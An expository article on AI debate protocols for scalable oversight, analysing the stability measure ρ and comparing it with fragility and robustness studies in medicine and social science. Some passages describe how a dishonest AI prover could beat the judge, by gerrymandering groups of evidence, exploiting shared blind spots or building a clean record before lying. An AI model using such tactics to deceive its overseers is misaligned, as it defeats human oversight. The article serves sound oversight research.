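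They use these weights in a simpler debate. The prover splits the claim and answers every subclaim. Its opponent can object that the split is too sensitive, and the prover loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover's conclusion is false, the subclaims it answered wrongly must form a set that flips the conclusion, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Unlike the opponent in the original debates, this one never has to work out which subclaim is wrong.

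After d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so running the debate 5,000 times would catch a false answer more than 99 per cent of the time. If each split has 99 subclaims, a complete check of the same debate would cover about 9.5 billion final claims.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator needs a strategy fitted to the prover it faces, which is harder to reach in training. But both protocols work for the same class of arguments, and Li and colleagues prove that this limit is hard to avoid. If every split has a ρ of at least 4 and there are five levels, any method that learns about human judgement only by asking for judgements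 must ask for at least 819 to be right 90 per cent of the time. To do better, a method would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their judgements.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second AI system because they doubt that one of two debaters will always be truthful. One of their methods still requires the answer to stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If the answer stays the same whichever 5 per cent of the judgements are wrong, for example, ρ is at most 20. They cite a proof by other researchers that no method of this kind can work for every calculation, since a checker has to examine every judgement if the answer depends on all of them. Their alternative method avoids the requirement, but only where the judgements follow a simple algebraic formula. A database may meet that condition, but there is no reason to expect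 human judgement to do so.

### The 2025 definition and its correction

The June 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability that each subclaim is true given the answers to the subclaims before it. A split was stable if changing all of these probabilities by less than ε always changed the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, with ρ below 1. Errors therefore had to shrink at every level from the subclaims to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained that if the estimator assigned each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent, it should assign the main claim a probability of, say, 95 per cent.

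Barnes objected in the discussion that this excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. She thought the protocol did not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The revised definition is more lenient because it lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level. A prover can now use a short chain of necessary steps, though its guaranteed reward is then smaller, and a long chain is still impractical. Barnes had also remarked that stability trades off against the size of the argument, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest. The reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) reflects much the same trade-off.

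The 2025 version used independent evidence to obtain stable arguments. It called a question s-supported if each human judgement needed to answer it had s pieces of supporting evidence, and each piece was very likely to be right whatever the others showed. It proved (Theorem 8.3) that such a question had a stable decomposition if s was large enough. The construction adapted von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. At each level it took a majority vote over several copies of the argument below, and each copy had its own evidence. Five copies at each of four levels would require 5⁴, or 625, pieces of evidence for every judgement in the original argument.

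Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras warned that questioning the judge could not establish this independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. A wrong answer would do more damage than an unstable argument, which only prevents the honest prover from winning. If the pieces of evidence share an error, the majority vote may be wrong, and an honest prover would then defend a false conclusion.

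The July 2026 revision reports an error in the 2025 definition and replaces the conditional probabilities with marginal ones, which give the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. The difference matters in a case where eleven subclaims are all true and the claim is true if most of them are. The estimator estimates that the first subclaim has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, so are all the others. Each subclaim then has an overall 10 per cent probability of being wrong, and so does the claim, so combining the subclaims has not reduced the error.

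The 2025 definition excluded an estimator of this kind because its conditional probabilities are completely wrong when the first subclaim comes out false. But the prover sees those probabilities only when that happens. In nine draws out of ten, every probability the estimator gives is within 10 percentage points of the truth, so the prover has no large error to challenge.

The revision no longer contains Theorem 8.3. Stability now depends only on the subclaims' correct answers and the rule that combines them. The revision does not require the evidence to be independent, and it gives no guarantee that independent evidence will produce a stable argument.

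The judge still has to accept that rule, and a shared error can make it a bad one. A prover defending hormone therapy in the 1990s could have used subclaims such as "this study found less heart disease". Most of them would have been true, and no single mistake would have overturned the majority, but the conclusion was wrong. Li and colleagues use a stricter subclaim in their example of a majority of published papers, namely that the paper supports the conclusion and is also correct. An honest prover could not have counted the biased studies under that wording, but somebody would have had to recognise the bias.

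## Do redundant scientific arguments meet the requirement?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever many uncertain pieces of evidence together settle the truth. They hope that questions divide into precise ones, such as those a mathematical proof can answer, and noisy empirical ones. A proof may depend on every step, but a computer can check the steps of a formal proof exactly. If the answer to a noisy question depended in the same way on every study of it, scientists could hardly answer it.

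Their example is a drug that two thirds of the studies favour, where the conclusion holds if most studies favour it. With 300 studies, 200 favour the drug, and the conclusion changes only if at least 50 of those 200 turn out the other way. To deny the conclusion every time, an estimator must therefore be wrong about a quarter of the 200 on average, so the honest prover can find at least one study on which the estimate is off by 25 percentage points or more. The conclusion can flip at most four times as often as the subclaim that is most often wrong, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies, 300 or 3,000.

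### Votes, chains and assumptions

Calculating ρ for other arguments starts with a list of every set of subclaims whose joint failure would overturn the conclusion. The estimator's errors can be spread over these sets in any way that stays within the permitted error rate on every subclaim. ρ, the fractional block sensitivity, is the highest rate at which such errors can overturn the conclusion, divided by the permitted error rate. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, report that ρ equals, up to a constant factor, an older measure of how much a randomised checker must read to confirm an answer.

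The figure for two thirds in this table comes from the drug example, and the others are calculations from the definition:

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|
| One subclaim decides it | 1 |
| A chain of q true steps, all necessary | q |
| A large majority vote in which all the studies agree | about 2 |
| A large majority vote, two thirds in favour | 4 |
| A large majority vote, 55 per cent in favour | 11 |
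| A large majority vote, 51 per cent in favour | 51 |
| Any of these, plus one further necessary assumption | 1 more |
| Several chains of k true steps, any one of which is enough | k |

For a vote, ρ is the number of supporting studies divided by the number that would have to fail. If a proportion p of a large number of studies support the conclusion, this is

p/(p − ½).

The conclusion becomes much more sensitive to errors as the vote gets closer. If 153 of 300 studies (51 per cent) support the drug, the failure of any three of those 153 would remove its majority. The estimator can then overturn the conclusion while being wrong about each study less than 2 per cent of the time.

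Most scientific arguments also depend on something that a vote among studies can't correct. The 300 studies might all measure blood pressure, for example, when the question is whether the drug prevents strokes. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises this problem about the 2025 version of the protocol. It notes that most practical computations include at least one unstable point. A system might begin by restating the question in more detail, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows, however much evidence it then collects. The 2025 proofs assume that such points are known to everyone, including the estimator, an assumption AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

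The revised definition deals with them better. A necessary assumption adds only 1 to ρ, so the drug argument's ρ rises from 4 to 5. In the simpler protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent would challenge the assumption in one debate out of five and each of the 200 favourable studies in one debate out of 250.

Other methods handle a single crucial assumption less well. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adopts Chen and colleagues' condition that a small fraction of wrong judgements must not change the answer. It applies the condition to a method that restores an AI system to an earlier state between questions, so that the system cannot adapt one answer to another. In the paper's experiment, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements even when the full computation used 67 million. But Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not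 shown arbitrary tasks to be robust in this sense. An argument with 99 unanimous studies and one necessary assumption is not, because changing 1 per cent of the judgements can overturn it. A checker who picked judgements at random would reach the assumption only once in 100 tries. The argument's ρ is still only about 3, and with Li and colleagues' weights the opponent picks the assumption a third of the time.

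### Why independence does not lower ρ

Two separate arguments of 10 steps each, with a 1 per cent risk of error at each step, fail together only about 0.9 per cent of the time by Wimsatt's formula p^m. But stability has to hold however the errors are related, so this gain can't be relied on. An estimator can doubt the first step of both arguments in the same 1 per cent of cases, the second step of both in another 1 per cent, and so on. The arguments then fail together 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than the worst case for one argument alone.

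ρ is the number of steps in the shortest sound argument. Adding more 10-step arguments to the first two therefore leaves ρ at 10. Adding a sound three-step argument lowers it to 3, because the prover can then use that argument instead.

A majority vote over 11 lines that each err 20 per cent of the time shows the same loss. If all 11 subclaims are true and the estimator's errors coincide in the worst possible way, exactly six are judged wrongly at once, making the majority wrong, in 37 per cent of cases, even though the error rate on each stays within 20 per cent. With independent errors the figure was 1.2 per cent. With 21 lines the worst case rises slightly, to 38 per cent.

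A unanimous vote among three studies therefore has a ρ of 1.5, and one among 300 has a ρ of 2. By this measure, a single decisive experiment is the most stable argument, with a ρ of 1. Suppose a dozen methods of counting molecules each rest on five necessary steps. A prover who relies on one method needs a ρ of 5, but a prover who claims that most of the dozen methods agree needs a ρ of 10.

Perrin still had good reason to use a dozen methods. A prover who offers one experiment needs the judge to accept that it settles whether molecules exist, and around 1900 few sceptics would have accepted that. Agreement among the dozen makes a better rule for reaching the conclusion, because the rule still gives the right answer when some of the methods are faulty. But a stricter rule, while harder to satisfy by mistake, is easier for the estimator to attack. For nine studies that are all correct, ρ is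 1 if the rule requires only one correct study, 1.8 if it requires a majority, 3 if it requires seven, and 9 if it requires all nine.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by asking several judges the same question, or by rewording it, and taking the majority answer. This works well against independent mistakes. If a conclusion needs 100 judgements and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, at least one will be wrong in 63 per cent of cases. Taking the majority answer of five independent people on each judgement cuts that to about 0.1 per cent. But ρ rises from 100 to 167, because three wrong answers out of 500 can now overturn the conclusion, a smaller share than one out of 100. To lower ρ, the prover needs another argument for the same conclusion, one that avoids most of the 100 judgements.

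Evidence can therefore be overwhelming and still fail the requirement. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot published the numbers of boys and girls christened in London in each of the previous 82 years. In 1629 there were 5,218 boys and 4,683 girls. If boys and girls were equally likely, an excess of boys this large would occur less than once in ten million such years. But if the prover presents the 9,901 christenings as a vote, 268 wrong entries would reverse the result, and ρ is about 19.

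The prover could instead make each of the 82 years a subclaim. Boys outnumbered girls in every year, so ρ is 2. But if the debaters then divide the year 1629 into its separate christenings, the argument is sensitive again one level lower. Regrouping helps only if the judge can judge a whole year at once, for instance by reading an existing total.

A ρ of 19 is more reasonable than it may seem. If parents had left a tenth of their daughters unchristened, the registers would have shown much the same excess even if equal numbers of boys and girls had been born. Counting more christenings would not have revealed this. ρ measures the smallest shared error of this kind that would change the answer. Li and colleagues defend the requirement on similar grounds. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step but changes with individual pieces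 of evidence.

So Brown-Cohen and colleagues' expectation is right for conclusions that most of the evidence supports by a wide margin, if the judge can assess the evidence in fairly large pieces. It is less convincing for the many scientific results that depend on a slight tendency in a large number of observations.

### Several levels of evidence

Small differences in ρ matter more when an argument has several levels, because the number of debates needed to catch a lie grows roughly as ρ^d. Suppose 81 pieces of evidence support a claim through four levels of three-way votes. Each claim at the lowest level depends on three pieces of evidence, each claim at the next level depends on three of those claims, and so on.

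If every piece is true, ρ is 1.5 at each vote and ρ⁴ is about 5. If only two of the three subclaims hold at every vote on the way down, ρ is 2 and ρ⁴ is 16. The conclusion then depends on 16 pieces of evidence and fails if any one of them is false. If the argument needs all 81 pieces, ρ is 3 at each vote and ρ⁴ is 81.

A two-thirds majority at each of four levels gives a total of 4⁴, or 256, and a 55 per cent majority gives 14,641. A single necessary assumption in one split adds relatively little, but one in every split raises the total from 16 to 81 for large unanimous votes and from 256 to 625 for two-thirds votes.

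Prover-estimator debate also uses one value of ρ for every level, so the least stable split determines the stakes for the whole debate. If three splits have a ρ of 2 and a fourth has a ρ of 10, the stakes must allow for 10⁴, or 10,000. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the chance of catching a lie depends on each split's own sensitivity, so the corresponding figure is 2 × 2 × 2 × 10, or 80.

It might seem better to put all 81 pieces into one vote. If all of them are true, 41 would have to fail before the conclusion changed, whereas 16 failures in the right places are enough to overturn the four levels of votes. But wide votes are costly for the estimator. In the revised proof, it gives a probability to every possible pattern of answers to the subclaims, and there are 2^q patterns for q subclaims. The proof's limit on the size of the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), so each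 additional subclaim multiplies it by eight:

| Arrangement of 81 true pieces | ρ^d | 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels of three-way votes | 5.1 | 512 |
| Two levels of nine-way votes | 3.2 | 134 million |
| One vote among all 81 | 2.0 | about 10⁷³ |

These are upper bounds, and a better estimator might need much less. AISI lists removing some of the factors, or proving them necessary, as an open problem. The stated bounds for Li and colleagues' protocol have no such exponential factor. For a simple vote, the protocol's opponent only has to give equal weight to every piece that the prover says is true.

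As the proof stands, a prover could not present 300 drug studies in a single split and would have to group them. Choosing the groups gives the prover some power over the result, much as drawing constituency boundaries does in an election. With four levels of three-way votes, a claim can win with 16 true pieces and 65 false ones. Random grouping would greatly reduce the danger. If each piece independently had a two-thirds chance of being true, the claim would win about 98 per cent of the time. But the judge would need to insist on random grouping or something like it, because the protocol takes the rule for combining the answers as given.

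### Where independence still matters

If the prover claims only that each drug study found a benefit, it must add the assumption that the studies do not share a serious flaw. This assumption adds only 1 to ρ, but in practice it may be the hardest part of the debate, because the judge has to decide whether the studies are independent.

AISI treats this as a separate research problem and asks whether further debate could settle questions about independence. It warns that a judge could become overconfident if an AI system supplied many pieces of evidence that only seemed independent. Human judges add to this danger because their biases tend to be the same across judges and occasions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses a similar problem in deciding whether an AI system is safe, and lists combining correlated evidence among the tasks for which human judgement is systematically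 flawed.

If the prover instead claims that each study is also correct, it no longer needs a separate assumption about shared flaws, but it has to know which studies are correct. Suppose an honest prover in Li and colleagues' protocol names 200 studies as correct and is mistaken about 10 of them. The opponent picks one of those 10 in about one debate out of 20, and the prover usually loses when that happens. A skilful liar with a ρ of 4 and five levels might lose only once in 1,024 debates. Over thousands of debates, a developer could therefore see the honest prover lose more often than the liar.

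Independent studies help the prover because it can use one to judge whether another is likely to be right. But if the studies share an error that the prover has not detected, it will make the same mistake about all of them and defend a false conclusion without knowing it is false.

The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* calculates how such an error would have affected the majority votes in the 2025 version. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 pieces is wrong less than once in a billion times. The note's example is a blind spot that makes every piece fail together in 1 per cent of cases and has no effect in the others. The majority would then be wrong 1 per cent of the time, however much evidence the prover added.

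An error that makes only a bare majority of the pieces fail can do more harm than this kind, which the note suggests is the most damaging shared error. A bare-majority error can occur more often without raising the error rate of any one piece. With 11 pieces, it could make the majority wrong in 1.8 per cent of cases. With very many pieces, the figure approaches 2 per cent, the limit given by a ρ of 2.

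As a partial defence, the note proposes estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, calculating the greatest remaining risk and rejecting the vote if that risk is too high. It acknowledges that a patient dishonest prover could build up a good record first. The argument applies only to the 2025 construction, not to the revised theorem, which no longer assumes independence. The blind spot could still mislead anyone deciding whether a majority of the evidence is a good enough reason to believe the conclusion.

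### Are such arguments common?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes doubted that the protocol should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. She saw two reasons for hope. The first was that the problem might seldom arise in practice, perhaps because debaters usually have a compact and stable enough argument for anything they know. The second was that someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters could easily tell which part of an argument contained a flaw. Such a protocol could accept some long, unstable arguments, because an opponent would know where to look for a flaw.

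Barnes thought exceptions to the first hope were easy to find, though they might be rare. Her example, which she credited to Paul Christiano, was a system that learns to translate without ever seeing examples of translated text. Its evidence for what a sentence means may be that one reading fits slightly better than another across millions of other sentences. If 51 per cent of a million independent comparisons favoured that reading, the result would be practically certain, but ρ would be 51. The argument would also be far too long for a person to follow.

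She also said that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The calculations above support only part of this. A debater with a 30-step solution to a physics problem gains no stability from a second 30-step solution, but a four-step argument from the conservation of energy would reduce ρ from 30 to 4 if the judge accepted it as enough.

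Barnes described stability and compactness, and Geoffrey Irving added in reply that the prover must know the answers to its subclaims. In scientific arguments, Irving's condition often conflicts with the other two. Dividing the evidence into large pieces keeps an argument compact, but the prover may not know whether each piece is correct. Smaller pieces are easier to judge but add levels and necessary steps.

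Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist. In his proposed test, debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another specific theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting. He meant the test to stand in for research advice in general, including looser questions such as which experiment to run next.

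Irving agreed with Barnes that the question needs experiments, and said most studies of debate since hers had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She also wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the correct answer very reliably, rather than whether it does somewhat better than a baseline.

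## How often do published conclusions survive changes to their evidence?

Medical researchers and economists have their own ways to measure how small a change in the evidence would overturn a published result. Some alter or remove a few data points and repeat the calculation. Others give the same data to several analysts. Some of these methods come close to measuring ρ, though none was designed to, and they apply to real conclusions rather than invented ones.

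### How many patients does a result depend on?

Suppose that 1 of 100 patients dies on a new drug and 9 of 100 die on a placebo. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 1.8 per cent of the time. This figure is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 5 per cent. One more death on the drug would have raised the p-value to 5.8 per cent and made the result non-significant, so the trial has a fragility index of 1.

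Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues introduced the fragility index in 2014. It is the number of additional patients in the group with fewer deaths, heart attacks or other events who would need to have had an event for the result to lose statistical significance. Across 399 trials in leading medical journals, with a median of 682 patients, the median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53 per cent of the trials, the index was smaller than the number of patients the researchers had lost contact with, so the missing outcomes might have been enough to remove the significance.

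Trials in intensive care tend to have lower indexes. *The Fragility Index in Multicenter Randomized Controlled Critical Care Trials* gives a median of 2 for 56 trials that found a significant effect on deaths, and more than 40 per cent had an index of 0 or 1. An abstract in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2019) gives a median of 3 for 166 trials in anaesthesia and critical care. *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials* (Matics, Khan and colleagues, 2017) gives a median of 7, but for only 17 trials. Much of the difference may come from the size of the trials. The 166 trials had a median of 207 patients, so an index of 3 is about 1.4 per cent of a typical trial, compared with about 1.2 per cent (8 patients out of 682) in the trials that Walsh and colleagues studied.

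The fragility index and ρ can rank trials differently, because the index counts patients and ρ depends on error rates. Suppose a larger trial has 200 deaths among 4,000 patients on a drug and 250 among 4,000 on a placebo. Its p-value is about the same as the small trial's, but its fragility index is 9, so one isolated mistake could not remove its significance. A systematic error could do so more easily than in the small trial, because it would need to affect only 0.24 per cent of the survivors on the drug (9 of 3,800), compared with 1 per cent (1 of 99) in the small trial. If a prover made each patient's outcome a separate subclaim, ρ would be about 100 for the small trial and more than 400 for the large one.

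But a conclusion can hold up even when its p-value is fragile. Nine more deaths on the drug would raise the large trial's p-value to just over 5 per cent, but would lower the estimated reduction in deaths only from 20 to 16 per cent. A doctor who had thought the drug probably worked would have little reason to change their mind. It would take more than 50 extra deaths to make the drug look harmful. Trials also tend to have low indexes because their planners usually recruit only as many patients as they expect to need.

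In *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024) called for better interpretation of the index. The index depends partly on the analyst's choices, which include the statistical test, the significance level and the group whose outcomes change (Lin and Chu, 2022, *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R*). For instance, a chi-squared test without the usual correction would give the small trial an index of 2 instead of 1. An older measure, which *Fragility measures for typical cases* traces to the physician Alvan Feinstein, doesn't use the significance threshold. It measures how much the estimate shifts when two outcomes change.

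### From one study to many

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, so its conclusion may be less fragile than theirs. Atal and colleagues extended the fragility index to meta-analyses. *Fragility Index of Recently Published Meta-Analyses in Pediatric Urology* defines this version as the smallest number of outcomes, in one or more of the studies, that would have to change for the combined result to gain or lose statistical significance. Xing, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses*, observed that researchers still knew little about its properties.

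Removing whole studies is often more useful for debate, because a judge may be able to assess a study but not thousands of individual patients. In a leave-one-study-out check, the analyst repeats the meta-analysis without each study in turn. As with the fragility index, how robust the conclusion looks depends on whether the analyst looks at the p-value or the estimate.

Suppose five trials of a treatment each find that it lowers blood pressure by 7.5 points, with a standard error of 7.9. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate. In five trials of another treatment, four small ones find no effect, with standard errors of 10, and a larger one finds a reduction of 15 points, with a standard error of 5. Combining each treatment's trials in a meta-analysis gives the same result for both, a statistically significant reduction of 7.5 points with a standard error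 of about 3.5.

| | Five similar trials | One large trial and four small ones |
|---|---|---|
| All five trials | 7.5 points, significant | 7.5 points, significant |
| Without one of the similar or small trials | 7.5 points, not significant | 8.6 points, significant |
| Without the large trial | – | 0 points |

The first result loses statistical significance whichever trial is removed, whereas the second stays significant in four of the five cases. Yet the first conclusion is much more robust, because every trial supports it and the estimate never changes, while the second depends entirely on one trial.

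Leaving out a study imitates what should happen in a debate if that study turns out to be unsound, so the check measures a kind of stability. But it tests only one failure at a time. If a conclusion survives the removal of any one of ten studies, removing some pair of them might still overturn it, and ρ could be as high as 5. The check also cannot reveal an error that all the studies share, such as the bias in the observational studies of hormone therapy.

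### Dropping less than 1 per cent of the data

Trying every possible set of removals soon becomes impractical. There are about a billion ways to leave 4 people out of a study of 400, so trying them all at one second per analysis would take 33 years. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) instead estimate how much each data point affects the result, remove the points with the largest effects in one direction, and rerun the analysis to confirm the change.

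They applied this to several well-known studies in economics. In 2008 the state of Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and economists compared the winners with the losers. In Mexico, the Progresa programme gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages, and economists measured how much these households and their better-off neighbours consumed. Broderick and colleagues also examined seven randomised trials of microcredit, which offers small loans to poor households. The table shows how many people or households they had to remove to change some of the results:

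| Result | To remove significance | To reverse the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid improves self-rated health | 162 (0.69%) | 275 (1.18%) |
| Medicaid reduces days when poor health limits activities | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Cash transfers raise poor households' consumption | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
| Cash transfers raise their neighbours' consumption | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |
| Microcredit raises profits among profitable businesses, seven trials combined | 9 (0.03%) | 74 (0.21%) |

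Combining seven trials from seven countries did not make the microcredit result stable in this sense. More data of the same kind make an estimate more precise, but they do not make the effect any larger compared with the variation between households. Broderick and colleagues show that this comparison largely determines whether a result is fragile. If the data points' effects on the estimate follow a bell curve, dropping the most influential 1 per cent can reverse the direction of any estimate that is less than about

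0.027 × √N

standard errors from zero, where N is the sample size. For 10,000 people this is 2.7 standard errors, and for a million it is 27. An estimate needs to be only about two standard errors from zero to be significant. Very large studies can therefore detect effects so slight that a small systematic error could reverse them, much as a vote of 51 per cent is fragile however many people vote.

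Of the measures in this section, data dropping comes closest to measuring stability, because it looks for the most damaging change rather than a typical one. If no set smaller than 6.63 per cent of the poor households could reverse the result about their consumption, ρ would be at most about 15. The method may overlook a smaller set, though, so it can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is stable. *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* shows that many methods of this kind can miss real fragility even in simple regressions.

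In the largest microcredit trial, which covered 16,561 households in Mexico, removing one household reverses the sign of the estimated effect but hardly changes the conclusion. With all the households included, access to loans lowered business profits by an estimated average of $4.55 every two weeks, after adjustment for local prices. When Broderick and colleagues removed a single household, this became a gain of $0.40. But the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so it gave no good reason to believe that the loans reduced profits. The 95 per cent confidence interval rules out an average gain of more than about $7.00 with that household and about $6.70 without it, so in both cases the conclusion is that the loans did not raise average profits by much. Removing 15 households changes the conclusion more, producing a statistically significant gain of $7.03 and an interval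 that extends to about $12.

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, argue that such extreme fragility is a sign of unusual data. For ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, they proved that removing a tiny share of a large sample will almost certainly make little difference if the observations are independent and extreme values are rare. In the cash-transfer study, many of the influential households consumed 5 or 10 standard deviations more than the average, and some more than 20. When Azar and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that gives extreme values less weight, their estimates were close to the original ones, but they had to remove roughly two to six times as many households to reverse the direction of the estimates.

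Broderick and colleagues, however, stress that results can be fragile without any outliers. The result for the neighbours was fragile even though the original analysis had already excluded the households with the highest consumption. The two positions are compatible because Azar and colleagues' guarantee covers only removals of a very small share of the sample, and they prove that it fails for a fixed share such as 1 per cent. An economist should look for extreme values if removing three households can change a result, but the effect may simply be small if it takes 1 per cent of a large sample. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

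### The same data in different hands

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant difference in that direction and nine found no significant difference. The teams' odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

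Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles, and had them test nine hypotheses about which parts of the brain were active. In the results, published in 2020, an average of a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis. Some teams reached different conclusions even though their maps of brain activity were very similar before they decided which parts were significant. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which describes a similar project in epidemiology, reports that the differences came partly from the software and partly from how the teams allowed for testing many places in the brain at once.

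The answers varied more in a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and the teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models on the same survey data. About 25 per cent of the models showed a significant reduction in support, 17 per cent showed a significant increase, and the rest showed no significant effect. The teams' decisions, which Breznau and colleagues recorded in detail, left 95 per cent of the variation unexplained.

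In a 2025 ecology study by Elliot Gould and colleagues, 174 teams analysed data on two questions. The first was whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings. Most analyses found that they do, although the size of the effect ranged from large to almost nothing. The second was whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but a few analyses found very large ones. The same project can therefore contain both a fairly robust conclusion and a question that the data do not settle.

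In these studies, each team chose the analysis it thought best and nobody looked for the most damaging one, so the results do not measure stability directly. A prover could still treat the teams' results as votes. With 20 of 29 teams in favour, the conclusion about red cards would have a ρ of about 3. But all 29 teams relied on the same ratings of players' skin colour, so an error in the ratings could have affected every team's result.

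The wording of the question can matter as much as the analysis. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, sociologists who re-examined the football study found that the teams had interpreted its question in four different ways. In a debate, the choice of interpretation would be one more necessary assumption.

### Large tests in 2026

The organisers of earlier projects may have chosen questions they expected analysts to disagree on. SCORE, an American research programme on the credibility of social science, avoided this by sampling from the published literature. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

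In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave each claim to at least five analysts. Of the 504 new analyses, 74 per cent supported the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite.

All the analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority did for 80. If each of five analysts had had a 74 per cent chance of supporting any given claim, only about 22 claims would have had unanimous support, so some claims were much more robust than others. Nearly half of the experimental claims had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. Aczel and colleagues suggest this is because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. They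 found no large differences between economics, political science and psychology.

The analysts agreed less about the size of an effect than about whether it existed. Only 34 per cent of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and the median estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.35. The sample may have been more robust than the wider literature, because it excluded studies without available data and studies whose original results the programme had tried and failed to reproduce.

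The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, tested 110 papers from leading journals, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. Brodeur (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reports that its teams could reproduce the published results from the original data and code 85 per cent of the time. When the teams then made changes they considered reasonable, 72 per cent of the estimates that had been significant remained significant in the same direction. The figure was 78 per cent when they changed the control variables, 64 per cent when they changed which observations to include, and 45 per cent when they changed how to measure the outcome.

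Political science did slightly better than economics, at 78 per cent against 71. The comparison is not quite fair, because no team changed the outcome measure in a political science paper. But that change accounted for only 96 of the 2,368 economics results, and leaving them out would raise the economics figure by about one percentage point.

The estimates held up better than their significance. The median new estimate was 99 per cent the size of the original, and only three papers lost all their significant results. About 15 per cent of all estimates shrank to half their original size or less, or changed direction, whereas 28 per cent of the significant ones lost their significance. The published results had clustered just above the significance threshold, where a very small change can make a result lose its significance. Brodeur regards this clustering as strong evidence of publication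 bias. A prover would therefore usually have a more stable argument for the direction or rough size of an effect than for its statistical significance.

These rates may be too optimistic, because more experienced teams found fewer robust results and the papers came from journals that require authors to share their data. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, though not all of these affected the conclusions. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and Daley, 2026), another part of SCORE, describes attempts to reproduce results from a sample of 600 papers. According to the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, researchers could reproduce most results when they had the data and code, but most papers did not provide them. Reproducing a result checks a single subclaim,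 that the original data and code give the published answer, and does not test the result's stability.

A replication tests a claim with new data, so it checks whether the claim is true more directly than a new analysis of the original data does. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, also as part of SCORE. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 55 per cent of the claims and, counting each paper equally, for 49 per cent of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 42.5 per cent in economics to 63 per cent in education. However, education had only 13 papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

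Replication rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions, which gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. They also warn that one failed replication does not show that the original claim was wrong, since the new study may have missed a real effect or differed in an important way. One successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share a faulty measure or another flaw.

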